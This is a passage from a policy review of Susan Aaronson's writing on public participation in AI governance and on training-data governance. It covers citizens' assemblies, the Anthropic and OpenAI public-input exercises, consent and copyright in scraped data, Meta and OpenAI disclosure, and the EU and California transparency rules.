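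The list also gives officials no new reason to reply to comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US agencies must generally invite comments before they issue a binding rule, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones. NTIA had no such duty because it was writing a report to the president. Extending the duty to reports and strategies would address Aaronson's complaint more directly than a publicity campaign, though it would add work and might lead agencies to consult less often.

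In the earlier paper she proposed citizen science, in which volunteers help to run experiments or collect data. She thinks it makes contributors feel valued, but she acknowledges that the data can be inaccurate or unrepresentative and that many people may find it too much work. She does not explain how it would help with a question like NTIA's, which depended on how to weigh risks against benefits. Her examples of governments that have used the approach, Taiwan and New Zealand, don't show this either. The case studies she cites for them concern Polis, software that sorts people's written opinions to find where they agree, which is a tool for deliberation and doesn't require participants to collect scientific data.

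### Assemblies and company experiments

Random selection and time to learn give citizens' assemblies an advantage over open calls for comment. Aaronson reports that participants can generally explain AI afterward and feel heard. She says France, the European Union and Taiwan have convened assemblies on AI, but her references for France and the EU appear to be to ordinary requests for comment.

Her American example was a national online assembly with no government backing. In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, used foundation money to pay 40 people to take part. They heard from experts and deliberated about the use of AI with administrative records, health records, browsing histories and facial recognition. Such an assembly costs far more per person than a web page, and no official had promised to act on the results.

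Companies have run larger exercises. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries for a weekend of discussion. Participants considered 56 proposals for dealing with bullying and harassment, with arguments for and against each. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, which let the researchers separate the discussion's effect from other changes in opinion. Aaronson does not report what Meta did with the results.

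The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Many participants in the OpenAI exercise worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about AI safety. For Anthropic, a representative group of Americans drafted a "constitution", a set of principles for training the company's model, Claude. The organisers found that a model trained on the public's principles was less biased than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's researchers, and equally capable at core tasks.

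This result is more concrete than any the three governments could show, because people's answers went into a working system and someone measured the difference. But the company chose the topic and decided whether to keep the outcome, and the public could not vote the company out. Aaronson also cites researchers who find no agreement on whether such exercises should involve citizens, "stakeholders" or some other group. A review of ten attempts to involve the public in data governance found that most failed to get a representative sample.

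### Using AI to hear more people

Aaronson and Moreno think AI could make large deliberations practical. Their main example in *Lost in Translation* is software that connects many people in a single discussion, modelled on how flocks and swarms reach decisions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared a version that included large language models with an ordinary chat room, having groups of 75 brainstorm for half an hour. Participants preferred the swarm version, and more than 80% felt more heard. But they were judging a conversation with each other, so the results don't show whether a government would pay attention to what they said.

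Such software can't create agreement where there is none. At a conference in December 2023, Aaronson's Hub used an AI firm's tool to look for common ground on how to govern the data behind generative AI. Attendees agreed on a few measures that seemed politically possible but on little else.

Aaronson and Moreno also suggest that language models could summarise large numbers of comments. Canada has since tried this in a 30-day AI consultation in October 2025. The consultation drew 64,600 responses to 26 questions, though this may be the number of answers rather than people. Officials used four AI models to read the responses and identify common themes. The law professor Michael Geist criticises the government's account of the results in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). When a government keeps the comments private, outsiders cannot check whether an AI summary has left out what people said.

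## Data governance as a condition of trust in AI

Developers disclose little about the data behind their AI systems, which puts chatbot users in much the same position as citizens who read an AI summary of unpublished comments. Users who don't know what data went into a model, or whether the developer had any right to it, have little basis for deciding when to rely on the answers.

Aaronson makes this argument most fully in *Data Disquiet* (2024), a CIGI paper that acknowledges partial support from the TRAILS award. It addresses the same questions as her 2023 working paper *Data Dysphoria*.

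### Where the data comes from

Developers of language models use two kinds of data. The first is data they control, including text they have collected or bought and "synthetic" data, which a computer generates to supplement or replace real data. The second comes from web scraping, in which a program copies pages from across the internet. Some developers do their own scraping, and others use an existing collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Washington Post analysed one of Google's data sets and found that its three largest sources were a patent database, Wikipedia and Scribd, a subscription library.

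A scraped data set mixes personal details, copyrighted work and public records from many countries. Governments mostly regulate data by type, with one law for personal data and another for copyright. Aaronson argues that this leaves no one responsible for the mixture. In *Public Utility for What?*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen similarly argues that American and European policy has concentrated on the risks of models and their uses and neglected the data sets.

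### Consent and copyright

Privacy laws generally let a company process personal data if the person consents or the law provides another ground. Someone who posted on Facebook years ago did not agree to help train a chatbot and may not know that their posts were used this way. Developers who scrape have no direct contact with these people, who would find it extremely difficult to prove that a model had used their data. In August 2023, 12 data protection authorities issued a joint warning about scraping but stressed websites' duty to guard against it. Italy went further that year and banned ChatGPT, then lifted the ban after OpenAI announced new privacy controls.

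Copyright law differed widely between countries when Aaronson surveyed it in early 2024.

| Government | Position on using copyrighted work as AI data |
|---|---|
| European Union | A 2019 exception for text and data mining, with doubt about how far it covered language models |
| United Kingdom | A proposed exemption, under reconsideration after a parliamentary committee objected |
| Japan | No permission needed if the purpose is not to enjoy the work, unless the use unreasonably harms the copyright holder |
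| Singapore | A 2021 exception for computational analysis, commercial or not |
| United States | No statute on scraping; courts decide what counts as "fair use" |
| China | Providers of public AI services must use lawful sources and respect intellectual property |

Her account of American law on scraping is muddled. She writes that courts have upheld scraping as fair use, which is a copyright doctrine, but her note cites a law against unauthorised access to computers. A page later she says it is unclear whether scraping for chatbots is fair use at all. That was the better description at the time, since the New York Times had just sued OpenAI.

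Websites can ask AI companies not to crawl them. According to a 2023 count, 306 of the 1,000 most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, 85 blocked Google's and 28 blocked Anthropic's. Other sites preferred to charge for access. In June 2023 Reddit, whose users write and moderate its discussions without pay, decided to charge outside developers for access to its data, and thousands of its forums protested. Aaronson asks whether developers should pay such sites, and whether the people who wrote the posts should get a share. She found no government addressing either question. She warns that writers who feel cheated may stop contributing, which would leave less information for everyone.

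### Accuracy, completeness and representativeness

Data that a developer obtained fairly can still be poor. NIST has warned that developers may choose data because it is easy to get rather than because it suits the task. A web scrape also captures one moment, errors included, and leaves out people who are not online. In 2022, about a third of the world's population had never used the internet, and in Africa only 40% of people were using it. Aaronson also cites research in which models trained on other models' output developed "irreversible defects", a growing danger as AI text spreads across the web.

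Aaronson wants data sets to be "accurate, complete and representative", a phrase she uses throughout her work on AI. This standard is demanding for a general chatbot because nobody can say what a complete record of the world would contain. In a note, she quotes the EU AI Act's more workable version for high-risk systems, under which data should be representative and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. A chatbot that answers questions about anything has no single purpose by which to judge its data.

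Aaronson also expects too much from better data when she suggests that more insight into it could limit "hallucinations", or false statements invented by chatbots. She attributes these partly to flawed data and partly to the models' assumptions. But by her own description, a language model predicts likely next words, and it can put together a false sentence from true ones. In her opening example, an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the mistake and ordered it to pay a partial refund. The customer got his money without anyone having to examine the training data, so liability can protect users in some cases where disclosure would not.

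### Open models with undisclosed data

In the debate over open models, on which NTIA consulted the public, "open" usually meant that anyone could download the weights. But the weights do not show what data the model was trained on. Aaronson therefore treats openness as a continuum, and her main example is the contrast between Meta and OpenAI in the early years of chatbots.

OpenAI became more secretive about its training data. In its 2018 paper on its first GPT model, it named the collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books it had used. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it mentioned only publicly available data and data licensed from other companies, and declined to give further details.

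Meta called its Llama models open source and published their weights. For the first Llama, released in 2023, it reported that 67% of the training data came from Common Crawl, 15% from C4, and 4.5% each from Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Since C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, about four-fifths of the data came from one archive. For Llama 2, released later that year, Meta described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It said it had removed some sites with a lot of personal information, but did not name them.

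In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson calls Meta "a model of openness compared to OpenAI", which is true of the weights. But the Llama 2 and GPT-4 papers differed little in what they disclosed about data, and a writer could have learned almost nothing from either about whether the company had used her work. Aaronson prefers models such as BLOOM, built by researchers from 60 countries, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, because their makers reveal much more about the data.

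### Why developers keep quiet

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, competition and safety. Knowing how OpenAI built a model would make it easier to copy, both for rivals and for people who wanted to misuse it. Aaronson adds that companies also withhold details because their executives face lawsuits over the data, though they are less keen to mention this reason.

The chronology only partly supports her explanation. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, before most of the lawsuits over training data, so competition may well have been the main reason at first. Meta's case fits her explanation better. The first Llama paper listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of its sources, and authors who sued Meta in July 2023 relied on this disclosure. Their lawsuit gave companies a reason not to disclose their training data.

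In response to the companies, Aaronson argues that secrecy harms everyone else. Scientists cannot reproduce a model if they don't know its data, and the public loses access to information about a system it increasingly relies on for information. She also thinks secrecy helps large firms stay ahead, since those with the most data can build better products and so attract still more data. She does not directly rebut the safety argument, but her proposal for outside auditors would partly address it, because an auditor can inspect a data set without publishing it.

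It is less certain that disclosure would make people trust AI more. Aaronson reasons that outsiders who can test a system will trust it, but she offers no evidence from users. She concedes in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that most people lack the skills or computing power to examine even a fully open model. They would have to rely on researchers and journalists, whose findings could just as easily reduce trust. If trust should match how trustworthy a system is, lower trust would still be a good result in those cases.

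### What she asks governments to do

*Data Disquiet* makes several proposals, most of them meant to give companies a reason to document their data. Aaronson would require firms to report every quarter on the data they acquire and how they use it, on the theory that a firm's handling of data matters to its health. Outside auditors would examine where the data came from, what the developer changed, and how the firm tested the data's accuracy and completeness. She also discusses a bill, introduced in Congress in December 2023, that would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for disclosing training data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In *How to Regulate AI?*, a 2023 commentary for Barron's, she suggested that Congress consider licensing firms that scrape data.

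Aaronson acknowledges that the quarterly reports have a weakness, because corporate governance rules don't cover privately held firms, public benefit companies or government bodies. In March 2024 that exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose data people most wanted to know about. A disclosure law that applied to models, whoever owned them, would avoid this problem.

Aaronson also wants international rules, because scrapers take data from many countries at once. In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024), an essay also partly supported by TRAILS, she reports little progress. About 90 members of the World Trade Organization negotiated rules on digital trade, but the text they settled on in July 2024 had no binding language on the free flow of data and did not mention AI. The United States had promoted such rules since 1997, but in November 2023 it withdrew its support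 for some of them to gain more freedom to regulate its own technology companies.

Aaronson wants AI data sets to be complete and to be built with consent, but these aims conflict. She warns that national security limits on large pools of data will make data sets less complete and representative. Privacy and copyright rules could have the same effect, since every person or publisher who refuses consent leaves a gap. *Data Disquiet* cites a Mozilla researcher's finding that Common Crawl could not represent the web, partly because Facebook and the New York Times block it. Aaronson doesn't say whether consent or completeness should take priority. Paying for data might ease the conflict, though probably not for people who object to AI on principle.

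Her author biographies from 2024 and 2025 list a project on how governments could encourage more accurate, complete and representative data sets. That project might address this trade-off, but there is no sign of a published paper from it. Her recent work with Moreno covers other topics. In *Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing* (2026), the Elliott School announced one paper on how AI could lead factories to overproduce and another on chatbot developers.

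In *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, Moreno and Aaronson (2025) compared what the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok say about responsible AI with their technical documents and the chatbots' own answers, and found significant gaps. George Washington University's press release (2025) credits that study to TRAILS. Their later paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), attributes the problem partly to the systems' opacity and to the way firms spread accountability among executives and designers.

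### Disclosure rules since 2024

In March 2024 Aaronson wrote that no country required developers of language models to disclose the provenance of their data. Since then, the EU and California have begun to require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main data sets and the most heavily scraped web domains. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to provide a general description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed it.

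These rules require more than Meta or OpenAI volunteered in 2023, but much less than Aaronson wants. Neither requires an outside audit, and an author will rarely be able to tell from a summary of domains or data sets whether a developer used a particular book.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why data transparency laws often disappoint. One problem is a "specification gap" between the purpose of a disclosure and what the developer has to disclose. A copyright holder needs to know which works a developer used, while a researcher studying bias needs to know which languages and regions the data covers. A single broad summary serves neither well. Another problem is an "enforcement gap" between the rules on paper and what regulators do to make companies comply. The second gap strengthens Aaronson's case for auditors, because a regulator who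 never sees the data cannot tell whether the summary is true.

### A search for common ground

On 7 and 8 December 2023, the Hub and TRAILS held a conference at GW on data governance for generative AI, which gave Aaronson a chance to see whether specialists could agree on such measures. About 130 people from universities, industry and government came in person and another 350 watched online, according to UMIACS's *Addressing Gaps in Data Governance to Promote Trust in Generative AI* (2024). In TRAILS's own account (2023), the first panel considered whether people who post online should have new protections when developers reuse their work.

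Using a deliberation tool from a firm called Consensus AI, attendees agreed on only a few measures, which were ways to reduce the harm from weak enforcement and gaps in the rules. Aaronson offers little evidence for the finding that they agreed on so little. It rests on her own observations as the organiser, and she does not list the measures, the questions or the number of participants. The attendees had also chosen to come to a conference on the subject, so their disagreement is weak evidence of the wider public's views.

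Still, the result is plausible. Cody Buntain, a TRAILS researcher at Maryland who moderated a panel, said afterwards that people from different disciplines easily identify problems, but that it was still unclear which to solve first and what trade-offs to accept. Officials running a consultation on training data would face the same difficulty even if they answered every comment.

### Governments' own records

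Aaronson has also asked governments to account for their AI programmes. She checked whether the AI policies that countries list on an OECD website had been evaluated. Fewer than 1% of the listed programmes had been, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's summary of her study. Some governments' descriptions on the OECD site did not match those on their own websites, and in some cases she found no evidence that a programme existed. The study dates from March 2023, two months before NSF announced TRAILS, so it is not the institute's work.

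The figure may be too low, because governments sometimes evaluate programmes without publishing the results. For Aaronson's purposes, an unpublished evaluation is hardly better than none, since citizens can't learn from it.

She has since applied the idea of regular reporting to government-held data. In *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, she criticises the United States for centralising its records on Americans. She wants Congress to ban a single combined data set and require the government to report quarterly on how it uses AI to analyse personal information in federal files and who is responsible for each use.
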